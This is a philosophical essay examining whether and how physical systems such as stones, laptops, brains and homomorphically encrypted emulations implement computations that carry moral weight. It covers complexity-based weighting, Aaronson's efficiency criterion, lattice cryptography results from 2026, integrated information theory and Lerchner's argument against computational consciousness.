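The copied labels have a weight of only one in a thousand, but that is enough to make a pleasant nap count as bad. If their weight drops to one in a million and the coarser interpretation takes up the difference, the value rises to about +0.2, so the proposal gives good answers only if its weights are good.

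### Where the weights come from

Tomasik suggests giving an interpretation more weight if it is simple, if the transitions it describes are reliable, and if the system would also have followed the program's other branches. He treats these as matters of degree, so an interpretation that fails Chalmers's conditions loses weight but need not lose all of it.

Tomasik also considers how natural a representation is. Putting one atom next to another represents 1 + 1 = 2 with little need for a convention, whereas a machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010 represents it only if we read its digits in the usual way. By this standard, a brain that represents the strength of a stimulus by how fast a neuron fires does better than a computer that stores the strength as a binary number. A functionalist should be wary of this standard, since it favours brains over emulations that do the same thing. The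 philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose suggestions Tomasik cites, notes that some criteria may bring back the physical features that functionalism was supposed to ignore. Tomasik adds that the simplicity criterion should already account for the greater complexity of mappings that involve binary numbers.

Simplicity is the criterion he makes most precise. He suggests measuring an interpretation by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which here is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes a complete description of the physical system and produces a description of the computation's states, step by step. The weight could then be proportional to

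2⁻ᴷ.

Each extra bit halves the weight. One reason to choose this formula is that if we picked a program's bits by tossing a coin, the chance of getting a particular K-bit program would be 2⁻ᴷ. Paul Almond similarly argues that if a short program can find an algorithm in a physical system, many other programs should find it too, but if only a very long program can, interpretations that yield the algorithm should be rare.

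No general method can calculate K. We can show that K is at most 500 by writing a 500-bit program, but someone may later find a shorter one, which would mean the weight we had assigned was too low.

### Lookup tables and programs

The penalty works well against the sort of labels that Putnam attached to his stone. Take a program whose state at any moment consists of 100 bits, and suppose it runs for 1,000 steps. A table that lists the whole run contains

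1,000 × 100 = 100,000 bits.

If the shortest way to interpret the stone as running this program were to copy out the table, that interpretation would have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe had a torture interpretation with this weight, the total would be negligible.

But a program can usually be shorter than the table if it contains the rule and starting state that generated the run. If the rule takes 2,000 bits and the starting state takes 100, a program of about 2,100 bits can produce the entire run. Apart from a few bits that specify when to stop, the program's length is the same whether the run has a thousand steps or a billion. Its weight is about 10⁻⁶³², more than 10²⁹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the table.

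This program receives a full description of the stone and ignores it, so it would give the same output for a bag of popcorn or an empty box. Tomasik's definition of K permits this because it sets no limit on how much of the computation the mapping does.

A few thousand bits might be enough to describe a person, even though a human brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses, because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and not its running time. A program could simulate the universe from its beginning and then locate the person. Specifying one moment and one location in the observable universe takes only about 800 bits, even at the smallest scale that physicists consider meaningful. If the laws of physics are simple and deterministic, and the universe began in a simple state, the whole description might be surprisingly short. If some physical events are random, the program would also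 have to list their outcomes and could be much longer.

### What every object would receive

If an interpretation can ignore the object, every object gets a contribution from every program, including the torture program. Normalising the weights to add up to 1 doesn't remove these contributions.

We could require an interpretation to assign a computational state to each physical state separately. The stone would still count as running the computation, because the interpretation can use it as a clock. The stone's temperature gives the number of steps that have passed, and applying the computation's rule that many times to the starting state gives the current state. Chalmers's requirement of a separate physical part for each component of the computation would exclude this interpretation, but it would then be excluded because of that requirement and not because of the complexity penalty.

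One could also accept the contribution as harmless, but this works only if our choices don't change the number of objects. Before normalisation, the contribution is the same for every object, so it cancels out when we compare one object with another. But breaking a stone in two would add another object and therefore more torture, however little.

The number of objects can also be enormous. A speck of dust with 2,100 atoms, far too small to see, has 2²¹⁰⁰ subsets of atoms. If each subset is a physical system, as Tomasik's definition allows, and each contributes torture with a weight of 2⁻²¹⁰⁰, the weights add up to one full case of torture. To prevent this, we would have to decide which subsets count as systems and how to avoid counting the same atoms repeatedly, and the formula doesn't specify either.

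The shared contribution can also hide the difference between a computer and a stone. Suppose a simple artificial agent has a 300-bit program and runs on a laptop, and explaining how to read the agent's states from the laptop's voltages takes 500 bits. The reading that ignores the laptop has a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰, and it is available for the stone as well. The reading that uses the voltages adds only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The laptop's total weight therefore exceeds the stone's by one part in 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, even though only the laptop is running the agent.

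A better rule would credit an object only with the bits it saves in describing a run. If a run takes 2,100 bits to describe on its own, but we can read it from a laptop with 500 bits of instructions, the laptop saves 1,600 bits. The stone saves none, because describing the run takes 2,100 bits with or without it. This rule excludes stones and popcorn, but it still needs the counterfactual conditions to exclude a stack of printouts from the laptop, which saves just as many bits while computing nothing.

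### Brains and laptops

The penalty for length is very steep, even between two legitimate interpretations. Suppose it takes 500 bits to explain how to read an emulated person's mental states from a laptop, and 600 bits to explain how to read the same states from a brain. Before normalisation, the brain's interpretation has 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight. One emulated person would then count for about 10³⁰ people with brains, only because memory chips are laid out more neatly than brains.

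Software also has layers. A program may run on a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a computer, and that machine may run on another. If each layer adds 50 bits to the interpretation, moving an emulated person into one more virtual machine would divide their importance by about 10¹⁵, even though they would notice no difference.

The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so a weight based only on length has to shrink about as fast for the weights to add up to 1 across all lengths. A gentler penalty, such as a weight of 1/K², would make the brain count for about 70% as much as the laptop, but that weight shrinks too slowly. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 bits, and if every one were a valid mapping with a weight of 1/100², their total weight would be more than 10²⁶.

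The problem goes away if we first exclude the bad interpretations and normalise only the weights of the rest. If a brain has three admissible interpretations, of 600, 601 and 602 bits, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A laptop with interpretations of 500, 501 and 502 bits gets the same three weights. The brain's extra 100 bits no longer matter, because each interpretation is now weighted only relative to others of the same system. However, the exclusion is what solves the problem, and 2⁻ᴷ only divides the weight among the remaining interpretations.

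### Very simple computations

Unless some interpretations are excluded, most of the weight goes to ones that contain almost no information about the system. In one of the shortest, the system is a two-state automaton that every process runs, with everything before noon as the first state and everything after noon as the second.

Suppose this interpretation takes 10 bits, so its weight before normalisation is about 10⁻³, and V assigns the automaton a value of only −10⁻¹⁰⁰. The automaton then contributes about −10⁻¹⁰³. The accurate 500-bit interpretation of a laptop emulating a person who is burning alive contributes −400 × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or roughly −10⁻¹⁴⁸. The trivial automaton therefore outweighs the burning person by a factor of nearly 10⁴⁵.

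Short runs have the same advantage. Copying out 1,000 steps of a 100-bit state takes 100,000 bits, while one step takes only 100. If a single step of agony has any value of its own, then under this weighting popcorn contains far more of it than of the full run.

Tomasik sees two ways to respond. One is that V might give simple computations so little value that they don't dominate. In this example, the automaton's value would have to be closer to zero than about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. The other is to accept that simple computations matter most, since they occur everywhere in physics and complex ones like people are extremely rare. He thinks the formula adds some support to the idea that suffering in fundamental physics might outweigh everything else.

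It would be odd to reach that conclusion this way, because the weight was supposed to measure how well a computation fits a system, and a two-state automaton fits because it has almost no structure. Setting V to exactly zero below some threshold avoids the problem, but Tomasik can't do this as long as he holds that everything has at least a little of every property.

### Sums that have no value

The opposite problem comes from very large computations. A program that runs the torture program once can be made to run it N times by adding a description of N, and some huge numbers, such as ten to the power of ten billion, have short descriptions. If that description takes 100 extra bits, the weight falls by a factor of about 10³⁰, to roughly 10⁻⁶⁶², but the amount of torture is multiplied by ten to the power of ten billion.

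We can keep describing larger numbers, and the values will keep growing faster than the weights shrink. If V has no lower limit, the sum goes to minus infinity for every object, so we can't rank objects by their totals. If V also has no upper limit, some programs contribute enormous pleasures, and the total depends on the order in which we add the terms.

Peter de Blanc proved a closely related result about expected utility in 2007. He considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, with probabilities that don't shrink faster than every computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every option is undefined. Moral weights based on 2⁻ᴷ raise the same difficulty, with interpretations in place of hypotheses.

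Putting limits on V makes the sum converge. If every computation has a value between −1,000 and +1,000, so does every weighted average. But if one case of torture is worth −400 and two are worth −800, a third can lower the value by only another 200. A computation that contained a million people in agony would be hardly worse than one that contained three. That is unacceptable to someone who wants to add up suffering, as Tomasik does.

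A better way is to prevent small objects from standing for huge computations. A stone has too few parts to match each component of a program that tortures that many people. If implementation requires a separate part for each component, only finitely many sizes of computation fit inside any finite object, and its total is finite without any limit on V. The divergence and the torture in the stone both arise because nothing makes the interpretation depend on the object.

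### Weights as probabilities

Tomasik also considers treating the weights as probabilities. We pretend that some unknown computation c, under some interpretation i, generated the physical system p, and ask how likely each candidate is. Bayes' theorem gives

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i).

The last factor is the prior, which could again be 2⁻ᴷ, with K now covering the computation as well as the interpretation. The factor before it measures how well the candidate predicts the physical details. A high-level computation can't predict them exactly. If every voltage below 0.5 counts as a 0, knowing that a wire carries a 0 doesn't tell us whether the voltage is 0.1 or 0.4, so we have to spread our probability over all voltages below 0.5.

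This version deals well with the trivial automaton, which predicts almost nothing. Tomasik hoped that the two factors might balance at a useful middle level, but a small calculation supports his suspicion that the laws of physics would win. Suppose a description of a laptop's program takes 500 bits and leaves 10 bits of physical detail unexplained at each step. A description of the laptop's physics, including its exact starting state, takes 5,000 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. After T steps, the logarithms (to base 2) of their scores are

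program: −500 − 10T

physics: −5,000.

The physics and the program have equal weight at 450 steps. After 1,000 steps the physics is ahead by 5,500 bits, a factor of about 10¹⁶⁵⁶, so the program has almost no weight. If the physics also leaves some random detail unexplained, the crossover comes later but still happens as long as the physics explains more per step than the program does.

This failure is unsurprising, because a description scores higher under Bayes' theorem if it explains the heat and noise in a wire, and functionalists want a description that leaves them out. We could score candidates only on the features that matter to the computation, but we would need to know beforehand which features those are.

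### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A mapping that takes 500 bits in one language may take 700 in another, and there is no physical reason to prefer either. In the online exchange with Johnson, Taylor compared this to a well-known feature of the universal prior.

The universal prior is a way to predict the next item in any sequence. It takes all programs that would produce the sequence so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts whatever the heaviest programs produce next. A program's length depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs it, so choosing a peculiar machine can make it probable that a row of nine 0s continues with a 1. Taylor argued that people accept this. The prior is consistent, though not objective, and machines that make odd predictions look odd to us.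 A reference machine on which popcorn implements a cat would likewise look "super weird to humans".

The choice of machine can matter only to a limited extent. Any universal machine can run another's programs if we put a translator in front of them. If c is the length in bits of the longer of the two translators (one for each direction), changing machines shifts K by at most c bits, and so multiplies or divides each weight by at most 2ᶜ.

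This gives a guarantee for some rankings. Let A and B be two systems whose contributions are all bad, and let their totals before normalisation be T(A) and T(B), measured as amounts of badness. On another machine, A's total is at least T(A)/2ᶜ and B's is at most T(B) × 2ᶜ. So A is still worse if

T(A)/T(B) > 2²ᶜ.

If the translator is 10 bits long, the guarantee holds only when A is about a million times worse than B. Real translators are more likely to take a thousand bits or more, which requires a ratio above 10⁶⁰². With Tomasik's invented values, burning is only 8 times as bad as drowning, so the guarantee holds only if the translator is a single bit long.

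Normalising raises the required ratio to 2⁴ᶜ, because the sums we divide by can shift too. If a system has both good and bad contributions, no ratio of totals guarantees that the ranking stays the same when the machine changes. A system with 10 units of good and 9 of bad is worth +1, but it is worth −4 if a new machine halves the weight of the good.

These are worst cases, in which every change of weight works against us. If A is 8 times as bad as B under each shared interpretation, and each interpretation has the same weight for both, then A is 8 times as bad on every machine. But we don't need weights to reach that result, because all the interpretations already agree on it.

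Taylor's comparison shows that an arbitrary standard can be consistent, but it offers less help in choosing one. People with different universal priors who observe the same long sequence will come to make nearly the same predictions, provided that some computable rule generated it, because the evidence eventually outweighs the difference between their machines. Evidence does not correct moral weights in this way, so two people could agree on every voltage in a laptop, however long they observed it, and still disagree by a factor of 2ᶜ about its moral worth.

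### Interpretations that do the computing

Kolmogorov complexity measures how long an interpretation is, but not how much computation it takes to apply. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, focused on that computation in a 2011 essay on philosophy and computational complexity. His example was a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. To use it, we would have to translate a board position into the motion of the water, and then translate the motion back into a move. Aaronson conjectured that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays just as well, needs about the same time and memory, and never consults it, which would mean the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess.

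Computer scientists use the same principle to compare how hard two problems are. They show that problem X is no harder than problem Y by giving a way to convert X into Y. The conversion has to be easier than solving X. Otherwise, the conversion might solve X by itself, and Y could be any problem.

The criterion identifies the program that ignores the stone, because that program has to carry out 1,000 steps to read off the state after 1,000 steps, whether or not the stone is there. By contrast, when a chess computer examines a million positions before each move, a person can read the move from the screen with almost no work, but would have to do a great deal of work to find it without the computer.

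Simply adding running time to the complexity penalty would not have this effect. The speed prior, a variant of the universal prior, roughly divides a program's weight by its running time. That would reduce the weight of the program that ignores the stone by a further factor of 1,000, after the simplicity penalty has already reduced it by a factor of 10⁶³². It matters instead whether the object saves the interpreter time, and a stone does not.

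Aaronson's criterion also excludes the two-state automaton. Working out that one state follows another takes no longer than looking at a clock, so no object can save us any effort. This removes trivial computations from the sum before they can dominate it. Some people will think the criterion excludes too much, because a very simple creature might have a pain that a modern computer could calculate in a moment, and the ease of calculating it seems irrelevant to how bad it is.

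Reading an entry from a lookup table is quick, but the table is too long. A table for a thousand steps has 100,000 bits, and one that covered every possible chess position would be too big to exist. An acceptable interpretation therefore has to be both much shorter than the run and much quicker than the program. These limits are imprecise, but the straightforward interpretation of a laptop meets them easily, and the known interpretations of stones and popcorn fail by a wide margin.

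### Computing with encrypted numbers

The hardest test for this criterion is a mind that nobody can read. Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but the user has to decrypt the data before working on it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result, which only someone with the key can read.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a bit, take a multiple of 101, add a small even number, and then add the bit. To decrypt, divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd or even. One way to encrypt a 1 is

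3 × 101 + 2 + 1 = 306,

and another is

5 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 510.

Someone who doesn't know the key can still add and multiply these numbers. Their sum is 816, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by the key. That remainder is even, so the result is 0, which is 1 XOR 1. Their product is 156,060, which leaves a remainder of 15. That is odd, so the result is 1, which is 1 AND 1. Any program can be built from these two operations and the constant 1. The toy scheme is easy to break, and its remainders soon grow too large, but real schemes are much harder to break and can keep the remainders small.

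### Taylor's argument

*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (Taylor, writing as jessicata, 2025) builds on a thought experiment of Aaronson's. An ordinary computer that emulates a brain is assumed to be conscious. The same emulation is then run under homomorphic encryption, with the key on a desk nearby. Taylor regards the encryption as one more layer of software, like a virtual machine. A company could run emulated people as encrypted workers and decrypt their finished work, which might include essays about consciousness. It would be strange if the encrypted workers wrote the same essays as unencrypted ones without experiencing anything.

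Moving the key one centimetre further away shouldn't make any difference, and neither should the next centimetre, and so on until the key is a light-year away. If destroying the key there immediately stopped the person's experience, that experience would depend on an event that could not affect the computer for at least a year. So the encrypted person is probably still conscious when no key exists.

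Chalmers's conditions support this conclusion. If the scheme encrypts each bit separately, every bit of the emulation has its own number in its own part of the memory. Many different numbers can stand for the same bit value, just as many voltages can stand for the same digit. The numbers affect one another according to the emulation's rules, for every input. Decrypting with the key maps these numbers to bits. Chalmers's conditions require such a mapping to exist, but nobody has to know it.

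The one real difference between the plain and encrypted runs is that the encrypted run has to calculate both branches of an "if". The computer can't read its own data, so it can't determine which branch to follow. It calculates both and combines the results so that the wrong one cancels out. If an emulated person decides whether to touch a hot stove, the encrypted machine also calculates some of what would have followed from the other decision. Encryption may therefore add computations to the run, but this gives no reason to think that the original person is gone.

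Taylor then draws a further conclusion. Someone who knew the computer's complete physical state still couldn't work out what the encrypted person was thinking in any reasonable time. "Reasonable" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, on the most powerful computers that physics allows. Yet the person knows what they are thinking. Taylor sees three possible outcomes:

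- Mind exceeds reality: even someone who knew everything real, and had all of reality's computing power, couldn't efficiently work out the person's thoughts.
- Reality has more computing power than physics does, as it might if our universe were running on a stronger kind of computer.
- Reality contains more information than physics does, such as a record of high-level facts that the physical description leaves out.

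Taylor finds the first outcome the least intuitive, because producing the experience seems to require extra calculation, and there is nowhere in reality for that calculation to happen. The other two outcomes imply that strict physicalism is false.

One commenter thought the first outcome was the most natural, and this seems right. Facts can depend entirely on something without being easy to work out from it. The prime factors of a thousand-digit number depend only on the number, even if nobody can find them. In the same way, the encrypted person's thoughts can depend entirely on the numbers in the computer's memory. The computer has already done the calculation that makes up the thoughts, though an outsider would find it hard to translate. The argument would threaten physicalism only if physical facts had to be easy to read, and a physicalist has no reason to claim that they are.

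### The lattice results of November 2026

The argument assumes that homomorphic encryption can be secure, even against quantum computers. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers generally believe it, and Taylor relies on that belief, giving lattice-based schemes as the example. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The security of lattice cryptography depends on the difficulty of problems such as Learning with Errors, which involves recovering a secret from equations that contain small random errors.

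In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that cryptographers use both generic lattices and structured ones, which have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. The attack exploits this structure. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems RingLWE and ModuleLWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though generic LWE apparently still can.

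The attack is relevant to homomorphic encryption because the fastest schemes commonly rely on RingLWE, over the same family of algebraic structures that the attack covers. The attack's advantage also grows with the degree n of the structure. Ryan gives n as 256, 512 or 1,024 in the encryption standards, while homomorphic schemes often use degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Even so, the attack doesn't contradict the assumption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives the running time for structures of fixed rank as n raised to a multiple of log n. This time, called quasi-polynomial, eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Ignoring constants, which are very large here, the attack takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 1,024, while an exponential attack would take 2¹⁰²⁴. Taylor needs to assume only that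 no polynomial-time attack exists, so even the schemes that Anthropic's algorithm weakens still satisfy the assumption as stated, though with a smaller margin than before. CIRG expects the attack to improve.

If someone finds a polynomial-time attack on structured lattices, encrypted minds could use unstructured ones, which also have homomorphic schemes, though slower ones. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for them. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, 2026) gives the result most favorable to an attacker, an algorithm for unstructured LWE under certain settings. Its running time is 2 raised to a multiple of n / ln ln n, which is still very far from polynomial, since ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is one million. The thought experiment therefore survives the results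 of 2026, although it may need a slower encryption scheme.

### What happens when the key is gone

The complexity penalty handles the encrypted person badly. While the key is in a file on the same computer, an interpretation can look it up there, at a cost of a few bits. If someone deletes the file, the interpretation has to contain the key itself or some way of finding it. These are the options, for a key of 256 bits:

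| Interpretation | What it must contain | Work needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt with a stored key | The decryption method and 256 more bits | Little |
| Search for the key, then decrypt | The decryption method and a search routine | Up to 2²⁵⁶ trials |
| Ignore the computer | The whole emulation program and its starting state | As much as the emulation itself |

Storing the key in the interpretation reduces its weight by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. A routine that searches for the key might be shorter than the key itself, and because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, the length of the search would not reduce the weight further. Either way, deleting a small file would greatly reduce how much the person's suffering counts, even though the computer would run exactly as before. A company that wanted to mistreat its emulated workers could encrypt them, delete the keys and claim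 that their suffering now mattered less. As with brains and laptops, this effect disappears if we normalise only over interpretations that have already passed a test, but then the test has to be right.

Aaronson's criterion could require that someone be able to find a quick interpretation from the physical facts. With the key gone, finding one takes far more work than running the emulation from scratch, so the criterion would not count the emulated person. Or it could require only that a quick interpretation exist. An interpretation that includes the key does exist as a mathematical object, even if nobody will ever write it down. It can encrypt a question, pass it to the computer and decrypt the answer, while the computer still does nearly all the computation.

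It is hard to defend a theory of moral value that requires someone to be able to find the interpretation. If the encrypted person counted only when an outsider could find the key, a new algorithm for lattice problems could change whether a computer contained anybody. It would be absurd to suppose that the cryptographers who studied Anthropic's results to find out which messages a future attacker could read were also finding out which machines could suffer.

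We can require only that a quick interpretation exist and still exclude the stone, as long as the interpretation must also be short and work for new inputs. A stored key adds 256 bits and works for every question, whereas anything stored for the stone has to include the answers, so it grows with each question we might ask. But we can't always check whether a short, quick interpretation exists. If we came across a computer full of seemingly random numbers, we might have no practical way to discover whether somebody was in there, and so wouldn't know the computer's place in the ranking, even though it would have a definite one.

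### Two people in one set of numbers

Encryption can also hide two minds in the same numbers. In the toy scheme, the number 15 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Someone with the key 5 reads it as a 0, and someone with the key 7 reads it as a 1.

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use a scheme of this type, which they say is fully homomorphic but not secure. They imagine a program that responds just as a certain person would, whether its input is a video of somebody asking the person's name or a video of a cat playing with yarn. They show how to construct a single encrypted input that decrypts to the first video under one key and to the second under another. The computer runs once, and its output decrypts to the appropriate response under each key. They argue that if the experience depends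 only on the algorithm and its input, this one run would have to be identical to two very different experiences. They conclude that no simulation can reproduce a particular person's experience.

A functionalist can answer that the computer is running the program twice. Each whole number from 0 to 34 has a unique pair of remainders when divided by 5 and by 7, and adding or multiplying two numbers adds or multiplies each remainder separately. The encrypted numbers therefore carry two independent calculations. Two experiences can occur in one machine without contradiction, just as two people can be in one room. Wegloop and Vach consider the view that a computation produces every experience it can be interpreted as simulating, and object that common physical processes would then produce a huge number of experiences. That follows if any interpretation is allowed, but not if an interpretation must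 be short and quick to apply, and the machine must do the computation itself.

Tomasik's formula gives the wrong total here even when the interpretations are good. Suppose each of the two keys reveals a different person in agony, with a value of −400. A weighted average of the two readings is −400, the same as for a computer with one person in it. An interpretation that used both keys would give −800, but it has to store a second key, so its weight under 2⁻ᴷ is about 10⁷⁷ times smaller.

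It makes sense to average interpretations when they are rival accounts of one mind, and to add them when they describe different minds. To get −800, we would have to know which interpretations describe the same mind before we assigned any weights. In the toy scheme, we can test this by changing one remainder and leaving the other alone. If we replace 15 with 20, the reading under 5 stays at 0, while the reading under 7 changes from 1 to 0 because 20 leaves a remainder of 6. Two labels for the same voltage, by contrast, always change together. In intermediate cases, such as a brain and its two hemispheres, each part can change to some extent without the other, and a weighted sum doesn't settle whether to add or average them.

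## Ranking physical processes directly

All the trouble with weights came from the interpretation i, and Johnson would do without it. If value belongs to a brain's physical state, nobody has to map voltages or nerve impulses to digits first, and the chain from system to value shortens to

p → V(p).

### Why start from physics

Johnson wants a theory of suffering to work like measuring an electron's charge, where two physicists get the same answer without first agreeing on a code, rather than like reading a row of voltages, which two engineers can interpret as different numbers. Such a theory could apply even to emulated brains and aliens. He compares doubts about whether it is possible to medieval arguments about whether alchemy could be made systematic, which ended when people built chemistry.

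Observers can disagree even about physical quantities. A 70-kilogram passenger on a train moving at 30 metres per second has no kinetic energy relative to the train but 31,500 joules relative to the platform. But physicists know exactly how to convert one figure into the other, and they can build theories on quantities that are the same for everyone, such as charge. Functionalists have no equally settled way to convert between interpretations. Johnson still has to find the physical quantity that matters morally.

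### Pleasure as symmetry

Johnson's candidate is the symmetry theory of valence, where valence means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. It presupposes what his institute calls Qualia Formalism, the principle that each experience has a mathematical object that exactly represents it. According to the theory, the more symmetrical that object is, the more pleasant the experience. A symmetry is a change that leaves a thing looking as it did before. A square has eight symmetries and a non-square rectangle has four, counting the one that leaves the shape where it is. The theory concerns the structure of the experience, not of what the person is looking at, so it doesn't imply that looking at a snowflake relieves pain. Johnson thinks this simple property underlies human pleasure, and that much of pleasure's apparent complexity is an accident of evolution.

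Counting symmetries could rank experiences, but it doesn't show where pleasure ends and suffering begins. Johnson's colleague Andrés Gómez Emilsson proposed a measurement that might. It uses the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy's technique for describing brain activity as a mixture of standing waves on the brain's wiring, then scores the mixture for consonance, dissonance and noise. Consonance would correspond to pleasure and dissonance to suffering.

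Johnson proposed the theory as an alternative to functionalism in 2017, along with a way to test it. He called its predictions risky and wrote that nobody yet knew whether they were right. Even if scans showed more consonance whenever people reported more pleasure, his dispute with the functionalists would remain open. The waves are physical, but they also reflect a pattern in how neurons affect one another, and an emulation could reproduce that pattern in its numbers. The emulation would then report the same pleasure as the person, whether or not it felt any, so we couldn't use its reports to determine whether pleasure depends on the physical waves or on the pattern.

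### Integrated information theory

The symmetry theory requires a mathematical object for each experience and a way to find it. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is meant to supply both. It ties experience to how a system's parts affect one another, regardless of how an outside observer interprets their states.

A simplified calculation uses the automaton whose two components swap values at each step, built so that each component actually sets the other's next value. If we know the present state, we can predict the next one with certainty. If we cut both connections and replace the missing signals with coin tosses, our chance of predicting it falls to one in four, a loss of 2 bits. Two clocks that tick independently between 0 and 1 have no connection to cut, so separating them loses 0 bits. The automaton is therefore integrated, while the clocks are just two separate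 systems. The full theory uses more elaborate measures, but they also depend on what happens when someone disturbs or disconnects the parts.

The theory also has a rule for where one mind ends and another begins, the kind of rule Johnson says functionalists lack. Among overlapping sets of parts, and among coarser and finer ways to describe them, only the one with the most integrated information counts. This rule can have strange results. Suppose each half of a brain scores 5 on its own and the whole scores 5.1, so the whole brain counts as one mind. If a surgeon cuts a single fibre and the whole falls to 4.9, the halves become two minds with a score of 5 each, and the total rises from 5.1 to 10. If both halves are in pain, the cut has nearly doubled the amount of conscious pain.

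Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough array of simple logic gates would have far more integrated information than a human brain, though it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that a grid of such gates would be conscious. Computers that run emulations rank lower by comparison. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that a computer can reproduce another system's function perfectly without having its experience, because the computer's own causal structure is different. Integrated information also doesn't measure whether an experience is good or bad, so a moral ranking would still need something like Johnson's symmetry.

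### Lerchner's argument

According to integrated information theory, some computers have no experience because of how their parts are connected. Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues more generally that running a program can never be what produces experience. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but presents the argument as his own, not the company's.

Lerchner accepts as ordinary physics that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage without anyone's help. He thinks that treating the voltage as a "1", one of a finite set of symbols, is a further step, which he calls alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but it doesn't change the computation, because someone has decided that both voltages count as the same symbol.

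In Lerchner's account, symbols stand for concepts, and a person forms the concept of red by seeing many red things and keeping what those experiences have in common. A program can sort pictures of red things into a group, but he regards the group as a dense region in a space of numbers, which becomes a concept only for someone who has experienced red. So a computation needs an agent who has experiences, forms concepts from them and then assigns physical tokens to those concepts. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker.

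He concludes that functionalists have the order wrong. They believe in the sequence

physics → computation → consciousness,

but he thinks it must be

physics → consciousness → concepts → computation.

If Lerchner is right, computation can't explain consciousness, because there is no computation until a conscious agent exists. Even a very complicated program would still need a mapmaker. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of what it physically is, not because of its program.

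Lerchner also argues that the content of a computation has no effect on the world, whereas a real pain must be able to make someone cry out. His reason is that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, and the machine would do exactly the same if its symbols meant nothing.

### His answers to the usual replies

One reply is that giving a computer a body, with cameras and limbs, would connect its symbols to the things they stand for. *From Maps to Metabolism* recounts that Searle rejected a similar reply in 1980, arguing that a camera only supplies more symbols. In Lerchner's description of a robot, a sensor turns heat into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a whole number, a program calculates with the number, and a motor turns the result into movement. The program handles only numbers. He points out that connecting a weather model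 to live instruments improves the model but doesn't turn it into weather.

Others reply that neural networks don't manipulate symbols the way older programs did. Lerchner answers that the numbers in a network are themselves strings of digits from a finite alphabet. He extends the point to analog machines. A clock with hands is metal moving according to the laws of mechanics, and it tells the time only because someone reads an angle as three o'clock.

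He also rejects the idea that consciousness emerges from complex computation the way wetness emerges from water molecules. Wetness depends on what the molecules physically do. A computation, in his view, is a description, and adding detail to a description doesn't turn it into what it describes.

He uses the example of a mechanical heart to argue against Chalmers's thought experiment, in which silicon chips replace neurons one at a time. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones a natural heart does, and patients can suffer as a result. Similarly, a chip that copied only a neuron's electrical signals would leave out the rest of what the neuron does. But an engineer could add a device that releases the hormones, and a functionalist could include a neuron's chemical effects in its functional role. The example shows that a functional description can be too coarse, but it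 doesn't show that every functional description leaves out experience.

### How the argument goes beyond popcorn

Putnam's stone and Johnson's popcorn are a problem because too many mappings fit them. Chalmers could answer with stricter conditions on mappings. Lerchner's argument would apply even if only one mapping fit a laptop and the laptop reliably followed every rule of the program, because someone would still have to supply the symbols.

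He does use the older kind of argument as well. A device steps through a fixed series of voltages, which one person reads as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock prices. "The mechanism provides the ink. The mapmaker must provide the alphabet." Gamez, in *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, gives an example that anyone can check. A computer's memory changes from

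011100100110010101100100

to

011100110111010101101110.

The change in the digits turns "red" into "sun" if they are read eight at a time in the standard code for letters, and "ruin" into "raid" if they are read six at a time in another code.

Gamez concludes that computing is a way we use things. Someone who wants to know when the planets will align can run a program, turn the handle of a clockwork model or wait and watch the planets. If all three are ways to compute the date, the solar system becomes a computer when someone starts using it as one, even though the planets move just as they did before. Gamez would not expect someone's use of his brain as a computer to make him conscious.

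These examples count against a theory on which pain depends on how an observer interprets the states, but not against a structural V, because reinterpreting the memory doesn't change how its voltages affect one another. A functionalist can therefore value that causal pattern whether or not anyone interprets it.

This is also the weak point in Lerchner's argument. Alex Bogdan objected in a reply to the paper that it assumes that having a concept requires conscious experience, which risks settling the matter by definition. A functionalist can even accept Lerchner's definition of a concept. If a computation requires meanings that only a conscious agent can give, then functionalists should speak of causal patterns instead of computations. Lerchner would then have to show that those patterns can't produce experience, which his argument about meaning doesn't do.

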